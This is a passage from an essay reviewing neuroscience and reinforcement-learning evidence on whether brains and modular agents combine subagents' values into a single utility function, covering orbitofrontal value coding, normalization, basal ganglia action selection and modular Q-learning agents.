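Hayden and Niv propose a simpler test of addition. If cells encode value, they should respond to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. The test is useful because cells that only identify pictures can look like value cells when there are few pictures. As far as they knew, nobody had done this test. A brain that passed it might still not add the values of different kinds of goods.

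*Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) came closer to the right kind of choice, because each option contained two different rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, one lost value faster than the other, and cells' responses changed to match. The weights may have stayed the same while the rewards became less satisfying, even though the result looks like a shift in weights. It is reasonable to count juice after a lot of the same juice as a different outcome, since a full monkey has reason to want it less.

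### When the scale stretches

*Value normalization in decision making* (2012) distinguishes two ways cells could represent value. In an absolute code, a cell always responds the same way to a given value, while in a normalized code its response also depends on the other values present.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys a choice between two of three juices and varied the pair from trial to trial. A cell's response to one juice typically didn't depend on which other juice was offered. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that choices based on such a code can't be circular. Ada, the traveller with circular preferences, would have to value at least one place differently depending on the alternative.

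Hayden and Niv reply that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could also get a better one, and strongly to the same reward when the other was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain this by range adaptation, in which cells adjust their sensitivity to match the range of recent values. Full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, which may be why mixing the pairs had so little effect.

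Suppose an apple-juice cell always fires between 0 and 20 spikes a second. If the best apple offer in a session is worth 5, each unit of value adds 4 spikes a second, but if the best is worth 10, each unit adds only 2. An apple offer worth 4 therefore produces 16 spikes a second in the first session and 8 in the second. Suppose a grape-juice cell has the same firing range and the best grape offer is worth 5 in both sessions. A grape offer worth 3 then always produces 12 spikes a second. A brain that compared raw firing rates would choose apple in the first session and grape in the second.

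*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers leaves monkeys' preferences unchanged, so some later step must correct for the cells' change in sensitivity. Inferring an agent's weights from brain recordings alone is therefore risky, because a cell's sensitivity may change by half while the exchange rate between juices stays fixed.

### Dividing by everything on the menu

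Divisive normalization makes the code depend on the current menu. Each option's value is divided by a constant plus the sum of all the values on the menu. With a constant of 10, the signal for option i is

vᵢ / (10 + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

Take two options worth 10 and 8, and a third whose value rises from 2 to 7.

| Third option | Divisor | Signal for 10 | Signal for 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
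| 2 | 30 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.057 |

The order never changes, because every option has the same divisor, so a chooser that always took the strongest signal would still have a fixed ranking. But brain signals are noisy, and noise matters more when the gap is small. If the odds of choosing the better of the two options over the other are e^(gap/0.04), they fall from 5.3:1 to 4.2:1. On a fixed scale with the same kind of noise, the third option wouldn't affect these odds.

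Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward Value-Based Gain Control*, found this kind of coding in monkeys' parietal cortex. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, then tested whether it affects choices. Monkeys chose among targets that gave different amounts of juice, and people chose among three snacks after bidding on each. When the worst option became more valuable, both monkeys and people chose less reliably between the other two.

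In 2020, Gluth and colleagues tried to replicate the human result with a preregistered repeat of the snack experiment and a version that tracked eye movements. Neither showed the effect. A valuable third option may still influence a decision by drawing attention. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports that people tend to look first at more valuable options, even after allowing for which option they eventually choose.

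Other evidence is mixed. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* found, in data from three sites, that a better third option made people less accurate in some choices, as normalization predicts, and more accurate in others. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that divisive normalization described people's learned values poorly. But *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* found divisive normalization in a frontal area, where its strength depended on the choice context. Normalization may therefore occur in some circuits without generally affecting choice.

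The subagents of a composite agent keep the same relative weights if the brain adds their utilities first and then divides the totals. If it instead divides each subagent's utilities separately before adding them, the weights change with the menu.

Suppose Worker values an evening's drafting at a café at 20 and a walk at 10, while Rester values them at 10 and 19. Worker's utilities total 30 and Rester's total 29, so with the same constant of 10 and equal weights, the options score:

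Café: 20/40 + 10/39 = 0.76

Walk: 10/40 + 19/39 = 0.74

Now add a tax return, worth 20 to Worker and nothing to Rester. Worker's divisor rises to 60 and Rester's stays at 39:

Café: 20/60 + 10/39 = 0.59

Walk: 10/60 + 19/39 = 0.65

Tax return: 20/60 + 0/39 = 0.33

With no noise involved, the person switches from the café to the walk because of an option they don't take. No single ranking fits both choices, as with Peitler's rule, which rescales each bargainer's utilities to the menu. Researchers can't distinguish these two arrangements with experiments that measure only the total value of each option.

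### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may make many of its choices without computing values, though they don't deny that it can compute them. They cite earlier work, including a 2011 paper by Vlaev and colleagues, on models that explain choices without giving each option an overall value.

In the priority heuristic, a person compares options on the most important dimension and stops if the difference is large enough. Otherwise they move on to the next dimension. Suppose someone offers a choice between two treats from the following list, and the rule is to take the earlier one if the dates are more than a day apart, and the larger one if they aren't:

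- 10 today
- 14 tomorrow
- 18 in two days

The rule picks 14 tomorrow over 10 today, and 18 in two days over 14 tomorrow, but 10 today over 18 in two days. These choices form a cycle without any conflict between subagents or change of mind. *Local Choices* describes a wider family of such models, which assign a value to each feature of an option but not to the option as a whole.

A swarm of bees shows how a composite agent can choose well without a complete valuation. Possible nest sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout typically checks three or four of these, not very accurately, then returns and signals how good the site seemed. Scouts for different sites compete for supporters until one site wins. No bee has worked out the full value of any site, though the scouts' signals correlate with site quality and someone recording them might mistake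 them for the swarm's values.

In the actor-critic algorithm, the actor can also learn which action to choose without its settings preserving what each action is worth. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with settings of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These settings give an optimal policy, but they rank the fourth action no higher than the first.

Hayden and Niv see signs of such learning in an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and separately which of two others gave punishments less often. When later asked to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to give up possible rewards for possible punishments by taking the less punishing one, apparently because they had learned to favour it over the other option in its pair.

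The last problem Hayden and Niv raise is harder to solve with better recordings. Cells that track a person's choices perfectly may encode either value or preference. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change preferences without changing how much the goods are worth, for example by drawing attention to one of the goods. Activity in supposed value areas changes when people's preferences change in this way. But if people's choices are the only evidence of what something is worth to them, it isn't clear that its value has stayed the same.

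### A currency without a utility function

Sripada replies to the learning argument that a common scale can be used during learning, before the moment of choice. To adjust its settings, the actor needs a signal of how much reward its actions brought, and this signal has to combine rewards of different kinds. An actor that no longer stores the value of juice may therefore have used a common scale to learn where to find juice.

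Sripada makes a similar point about heuristics. People tend to use shortcuts that suit the problem, and he cites evidence that they learn from experience which ones bring good results for little effort. On this view, value guides the choice of shortcut, though he concedes that people who have chosen one don't select among the options directly by value.

He also uses value to settle conflicts between systems in the brain. Suppose one system values A at 12 and B at 4, while another recommends B without assigning values. A number and a recommendation can't be added, but the brain can compare how accurate each system has been and how much effort each requires. There is good evidence for this kind of arbitration, but it is quite different from a weighted sum because the arbiter follows one system instead of combining their outputs.

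The most important case here is when choices depend on which other options are available. Suppose an employer likes two candidates equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic. If the employer focuses on each trait half the time and chooses by that trait alone, each candidate wins half the time. If a third candidate applies with a personality like the first's, those two split the choices made on personality and win a quarter of the time each, while the hard worker still wins half. Sripada argues that models of this kind still accumulate value on a common scale, even though the final choices fit no fixed utility function.

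This is a good defence of the common scale, but it abandons a premise that the argument about arbiters needs. Sripada distinguishes a mechanism that compares options by value from the utility function of economic theory, which exists only when preferences meet the axioms. If he is right, finding the mechanism in the brain doesn't show that the person's choices fit even level 2.

### Changing the signal

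The test for level 5 was to change a value stored inside the arbiter and see whether the choices change. Padoa-Schioppa's group did something close to this with monkeys. According to Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, a weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and biased the monkeys' choices predictably, while a stronger current made their choices more erratic. The predictable bias is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing a signal that merely accompanied the decision shouldn't shift it in a predictable direction.

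Choices also seem to become less consistent when the orbitofrontal cortex is damaged or switched off. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which people with orbitofrontal lesions made circular choices between foods significantly more often than others did. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the area in mice and found that the exchange rate between juices changed erratically.

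Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that inactivating a neighbouring area in rats didn't change their choices. Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that the value signals help rats learn, which would fit Sripada's idea of a scale that operates before the choice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, note that animals can manage simple value-based behaviour without the orbitofrontal cortex.

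Even in monkeys, the evidence linking offer value cells to choice is incomplete. Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found that when two offers were nearly equal, random fluctuations in these cells didn't account for which one the monkey took. If the cells supply the values that the brain compares, a chance increase in one cell's activity should tip a close decision, although the effect of a single cell may be too small to detect.

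*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) points out that several brain regions carry value signals and that interfering with any of them can affect decisions. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) presents value as a theory of what the orbitofrontal cortex does and cites work showing that the value cells there are sufficient to generate decisions. Their sufficiency doesn't show that the brain relies on them in ordinary choices. In 2026 Sripada still described the overall evidence for the common currency as contested.

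### Which levels the evidence reaches

For monkeys choosing between juices, the evidence supports level 2. Their exchange rates are orderly, and the cells' responses to one juice mostly don't depend on the other. This is not enough to support the same conclusion about people's choices in general, which often depend on what other options are available.

Level 3 requires more than cells that respond to both amount and probability, because an arbiter that followed the Nash rule would also have such cells. To test Independence, an experimenter would have to mix the same third prospect into two lotteries and check whether the signals and the choices kept the same order. Allais showed that people's choices often fail this test.

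These experiments don't reach level 4 because they don't measure what separate subagents want. The stimulation experiment provides some evidence for level 5, since changing a value signal changed what the monkeys chose. But the stimulation changed the value of juice only for a moment in a laboratory task, and a stable goal would have to guide choices between other goods on other days.

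## Action selection in the basal ganglia

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty can't walk to the food and the water at once. Even if its brain values both on a common scale, something still has to determine which need controls the muscles. One long-standing theory is that the basal ganglia do this. They are a group of connected structures deep in the brain that all vertebrates have. If the theory is right, they are the most literal candidate for an internal arbiter.

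### A central switch

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that these structures act as a central switch among command systems, the parts of the brain that can each call for an action such as feeding, drinking or escape. The switch would work in four steps:

1. *Bids.* Each command system sends signals to the motor areas, with branches to the basal ganglia. The branches carry the action's salience, meaning how urgent it is given the state of the body and what is nearby. The pattern of firing in a group of cells might encode the action, and the overall intensity its salience.
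2. *Brakes.* The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor areas, which holds every action in check.
3. *Competition.* Inside the basal ganglia, the bids suppress one another until the most salient one wins.
4. *Release.* The winning bid silences the output cells that were holding back its action. The other output cells keep firing, or fire more.

The argument for a central switch is mostly that it needs fewer links. If n competitors inhibit one another directly, each needs a link to every other, for a total of n(n − 1). With a central switch, each needs one link to the switch and one back, for a total of 2n. Three competitors need six links either way, but ten need 90 without a switch and 20 with one. The saving applies only to long links between distant parts of the brain, since Redgrave and colleagues think the competitors' bids still inhibit one another inside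 the switch. They also accept that much selection happens elsewhere in the brain.

The basal ganglia have to compare the salience of competing actions on a common scale, but salience needn't be the same as the value signaled in the orbitofrontal cortex. For example, responding to a faint rustle that might be a predator has to take priority over eating a large meal.

A switch that always picks the highest bid may keep alternating between two actions. After a few mouthfuls, an animal is slightly less hungry than thirsty, so it goes to drink, and after a few sips it returns to the food. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that feedback prevents this by strengthening whichever bid is winning. Suppose the bid for eating is 8, the bid for drinking is 9, and feedback adds 2 to the bid for the current action. An animal already eating keeps eating, because 8 + 2 is more than 9, and an animal already drinking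 keeps drinking. If the only outcomes are "eat" and "drink", no single ranking explains both animals' choices. But an agent maximizing a single utility function would also stay put if walking between the food and water took effort. Placing them side by side would remove that reason to stay.

### Testing the switch

Some of the best evidence that the basal ganglia hold actions back comes from rats. When experimenters use a drug to silence the basal ganglia's output cells in the substantia nigra, a rat can't resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if possible. It also never gets used to the touch. But it still coordinates its head and mouth well, so other circuits must organize the movement. Redgrave and colleagues add that rodents without most of their forebrain still eat, groom and defend themselves, whereas damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia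 seriously disrupts these behaviours.

These experiments show that the basal ganglia inhibit actions. The experiments are weaker evidence that the basal ganglia choose which action to release, because another part of the brain could make the choice and then lift the inhibition.

Simulations test whether the basal ganglia circuit could select actions. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) reduces each action's salience to a single number, so that the circuit selects an action by selecting a signal. In *The Robot Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002) put a model of the circuit into a robot. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) found that a model fitted to monkey anatomy and to the activity of cells at rest could select actions. This result is more persuasive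 than one from a model designed to select, but it still shows only that such a circuit can select actions.

### Vigour and urgency

Dudman and Krakauer (2016), in *The basal ganglia*, argue that in mammals the basal ganglia mainly control vigour, meaning the speed, size or frequency of a movement, and that other parts of the brain generate the movement. They describe an experiment by Turner and Desmurget in which monkeys reached for four targets, either in a fixed sequence or in random order. Inactivating an output structure of the basal ganglia slowed their reaches, but the monkeys still started on time and reached for the right targets. If the basal ganglia chose among the targets, the monkeys should have made more mistakes.

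Suppressing cells in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, also made mice move more slowly. Yttri and Dudman trained mice to push a joystick for water and used light to stimulate striatal cells during either the faster or the slower pushes. The mice learned to push at a different speed, but other features of the movement didn't generally change. The timing of output activity is also evidence against a switch. When monkeys had to wait before looking at a remembered target, the output cells fell silent long before the eyes moved, so removing their inhibition can't be enough to start a movement.

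Dudman and Krakauer also point to a bottleneck. In rats, about 20 million cells in the cortex send signals to the striatum, but the substantia nigra has only about 25,000 output cells. They infer that the output carries simple information, such as how vigorously to move. But a switch would also have simple output, since naming one action out of a hundred takes less than seven bits. They allow that rodent basal ganglia may directly command some simple movements, and that the basal ganglia may select well-practised sequences as single units.

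A related view is that the basal ganglia control urgency, which determines when an animal stops deliberating. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) showed two monkeys 15 tokens that jumped one by one from a central circle to one of two targets. The monkeys had to guess which target would end up with more tokens. Guessing early saved time because the remaining tokens then jumped faster, especially in some blocks of trials. During deliberation, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex mostly tracked the evidence for each target. Activity in the globus pallidus, which includes an output structure of the basal ganglia, mostly tracked urgency. However, only 107 of the 736 recorded cells were in the globus pallidus, and recordings alone can't show what the cells cause.

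In the model behind this experiment, a monkey chooses a target when the evidence multiplied by the urgency reaches a threshold. Urgency doesn't favour either target, but it can still change which one wins. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the evidence favours the left target by 0.3 after one second and the right target by 0.4 after two. If urgency has already reached 4 after one second, the product is 1.2 and the monkey chooses left. If urgency is only 2 after one second and 3 after two, the first product is 0.6, so the monkey waits, and then it chooses right at 1.2. An arbiter that only sets the deadline can therefore bias the result. For example, if the benefits of an evening's work take longer to bring to mind than the comfort of the sofa, high urgency helps Rester.

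Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that the same urgency signal affects both how soon an animal commits and how vigorously it then moves, and that animals adjust this signal to get the most reward per unit of time. That would explain why the basal ganglia seem to be involved in both decisions and movement speed. According to the commentary *Turning decisions into actions*, the competition between actions would then happen in the motor areas of the cortex, and growing urgency would force the selection of one action.

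### The dispute since 2020

Later work has complicated the switch model without clearly replacing it. If the output cells act as brakes, they should usually fire less when a movement begins, and the cells they inhibit should fire more. In *Neural activity during a simple reaching task in macaques*, Schwab, Kase and colleagues (2020) recorded from connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus while monkeys reached, and found that the most common change in both was an increase in firing. The evidence that output cells release movements by firing less is stronger for eye movements. *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons*, a monkey study of the substantia nigra, treats it as well established that output cells there fire less when the eyes move, but notes that their role in suppressing unwanted actions is still unclear in primates.

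Older accounts describe two pathways through the basal ganglia, one that promotes actions and one that suppresses them. In *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, Dunovan and Verstynen (2016) argued that the pathways don't work independently. In *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, Li and Jin (2023) also attribute action selection in mice to interactions between them. In *Excitatory drive to the globus pallidus external segment facilitates action initiation*, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025) report that a structure usually assigned to the suppressing pathway helps monkeys start actions.

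These results count more against the idea that the basal ganglia act as a simple set of brakes than against the idea that they select actions. The basal ganglia could also control vigour for some movements and selection for others, since the reaching experiments favour vigour and the eye-movement experiments favour selection. A more direct test would be to stimulate the channel for one of two equally attractive actions. If the channel carries a bid, the animal should choose that action more often. If it carries vigour, the animal should perform the action faster but no more often. If it carries urgency, the animal should choose sooner, whichever action it picks.

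### Picking a winner and keeping a deal

Even a perfect switch isn't the kind of arbiter that the argument for a single utility function needs, partly because it follows the highest bid instead of adding the bids together. Mark Humphrys describes artificial creatures that work this way. Each agent inside a creature, unaware that the others exist, suggests an action with a number attached, and a "dumb switch" lets the action with the highest number through.

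Suppose Bostonian and New Yorker bid their expected utilities for a weekend trip. The highest bids for Boston and New York are both 1, from Bostonian and New Yorker respectively. Philadelphia gets only 0.8 from each, so the switch never picks it over either city, although an equally weighted sum ranks it first. The switch also breaks Independence. Boston and New York both score 1, but a fair toss between them scores only 0.75, its value to each subagent. Under a utility function, a toss between two equally good cities is as good as either. The Nash rule breaks the axiom in the opposite direction, by favouring tosses. With fixed bids, the switch fits only levels 1 and 2.

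The other difference is that a switch selects only the current action. Suppose that on one of Worker's Tuesday evenings, television has a salience of 8 and work has a salience of 6. The switch is working correctly when it releases television, because it doesn't store agreements.

Something else could enforce the deal by changing the bids. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that signals about context can raise or lower an action's salience. If remembering that it is Tuesday adds 3 to work's bid, work wins by 9 to 8. Like a fixed penalty, a fixed boost fails when the temptation is strong enough. Work also loses if the television is on before the person remembers the deal, because the feedback that prevents dithering raises television's bid to 10. This feedback prolongs the current activity whether it keeps the deal or breaks it.

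One could test whether a brain enforces a deal or only selects the more appealing action by changing the deal while keeping each action's appeal the same. Suppose Worker and Rester swap Tuesday for Wednesday, and television and work are each as appealing on one night as on the other. If the person now works on Wednesday, something is responding to the agreement, because a pure selector would behave as before.

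### Giving more weight to the more reliable system

The brain may also have to arbitrate between habit and planning. A habitual system repeats what has worked before, while a planning system predicts what each action will lead to. Sripada mentioned evidence that the brain compares how accurate its systems have been. An arbiter could use this comparison to set the systems' weights, which would then change with experience. This change can be consistent with a single goal, even though it resembles the drift that the second test is meant to detect.

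Suppose a person driving to work wants only to get there quickly. The usual road takes 16 minutes when clear and 56 when jammed, and a side road always takes 28. Habit estimates a 10% chance of a jam, which gives an expected time of 20 minutes on the usual road. Planner uses a report of roadworks and estimates 60%, which gives 40 minutes. If the arbiter gives Habit a weight of 0.8 and Planner 0.2, the usual road scores 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 minutes. This is less than 28, so the person takes the usual road.

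The road turns out to be jammed. As in the bet on the weather, we multiply each weight by the probability its system gave to a jam. This gives 0.08 for Habit and 0.12 for Planner, or 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling. If neither system revises its own forecast, the weighted average time for the usual road is now 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32 minutes, and the person takes the side road.

Unlike Worker and Rester in the weather bet, both systems here want the same thing, so the sum

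w₁E₁(U) + w₂E₂(U)

is the expected utility of one agent with mixed beliefs. The change of weights is ordinary learning, and the driver fits levels 1 to 4 throughout.

This depends on the two systems having the same goal. A habit formed when the person was usually hungry may still favour the biscuit tin after a large dinner, and giving that habit more weight changes what the person pursues as well as what they expect. The arbiter also has to measure reliability correctly. If it counts only the latest forecast, it can swing between the systems after every surprise, although discarding old forecasts makes sense when the roads keep changing.

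### Learning agents built from modules

Researchers who build an artificial composite agent know exactly what each part's goal is. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent built from four modules with a single learner. Each agent moved around a grid where four resources were concentrated in different places. Its four internal levels, such as food and water, fell steadily and rose when it reached the matching resource. Its task was to keep all four levels close to a target of 5 over 30,000 steps.

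The single learner received one reward that combined the four needs. In the modular agent, each module received a reward for one need and learned a Q-value for every move, an estimate of the future reward that would follow. The arbiter added the modules' Q-values for each move and normally took the move with the highest total. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

Learning agents usually have to try random moves at first, or they may settle on a poor strategy. The single learner improved with a longer period of random moves, but the modular agent did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because a module that pursues its own goal makes the others explore. When the water module takes the agent to the water, the food module learns what is there.

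Halfway through another experiment, they fixed one internal level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's control of them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain part of this difference. If d is a need's distance from its target, the single learner's penalty is

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

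while each module's penalty is d² for its own need. These don't express the same goal. When all four needs are off by 1, the single learner's penalty is 2 and the modules' penalties total 4. When one need is off by 2 and the rest are on target, both are 4. So the single learner prefers to spread its shortfalls, and the sum of the modules' penalties is indifferent.

Fixing one level at 20 makes its distance 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If one other need is off by 1, correcting it would normally reduce the single learner's penalty by 1, but now reduces it only from √50,626 to √50,625, or by about 0.002. The module for that need still gains 1. The single learner may have neglected its other needs because its reward barely depended on them any more. A fairer comparison would use the plain sum of the four squared distances as the single learner's penalty.

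Adding Q-values also isn't the same as maximizing a sum of rewards. In standard Q-learning, each module's estimate is calculated as if that module will choose every later move. Suppose the agent stands at a fork, with food worth 10 on the left and water worth 10 on the right. It can take one of them, which ends the trip, or wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, each module's value for waiting is 9, because the calculation has the agent taking that module's preferred option at the next step.

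| Move | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The agent waits, faces the same totals at the next step, and waits again. Apart from an occasional random move, it stays put and gets no reward, though any positively weighted sum of the two rewards would favour going either way over waiting. An arbiter can thus add its modules' values with equal weights at every step and still fail level 4. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, at which waiting would only tie with the other moves, so their agents may have avoided the problem.

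The total would be correct if every module learned values for the same policy, the one the whole agent actually follows. If the agent would go left after waiting, the food module values waiting at 9 and the water module values it at 0, and the agent goes left at once instead of waiting.

The modular agent's results are evidence that separate goals can help an agent learn. They don't show that a single goal is worse once learning is over, and there are no agreements between the modules for the arbiter to enforce. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper by the same four researchers, suggests that these advantages may help explain why people have often described themselves as having "multiple selves". In the earlier paper, the researchers also suggest replacing the simple sum with another learning agent that would adjust the weight of each need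 as circumstances changed. Such an arbiter might coordinate the modules better, but its weights would no longer be fixed, and it would learn from its own reward.
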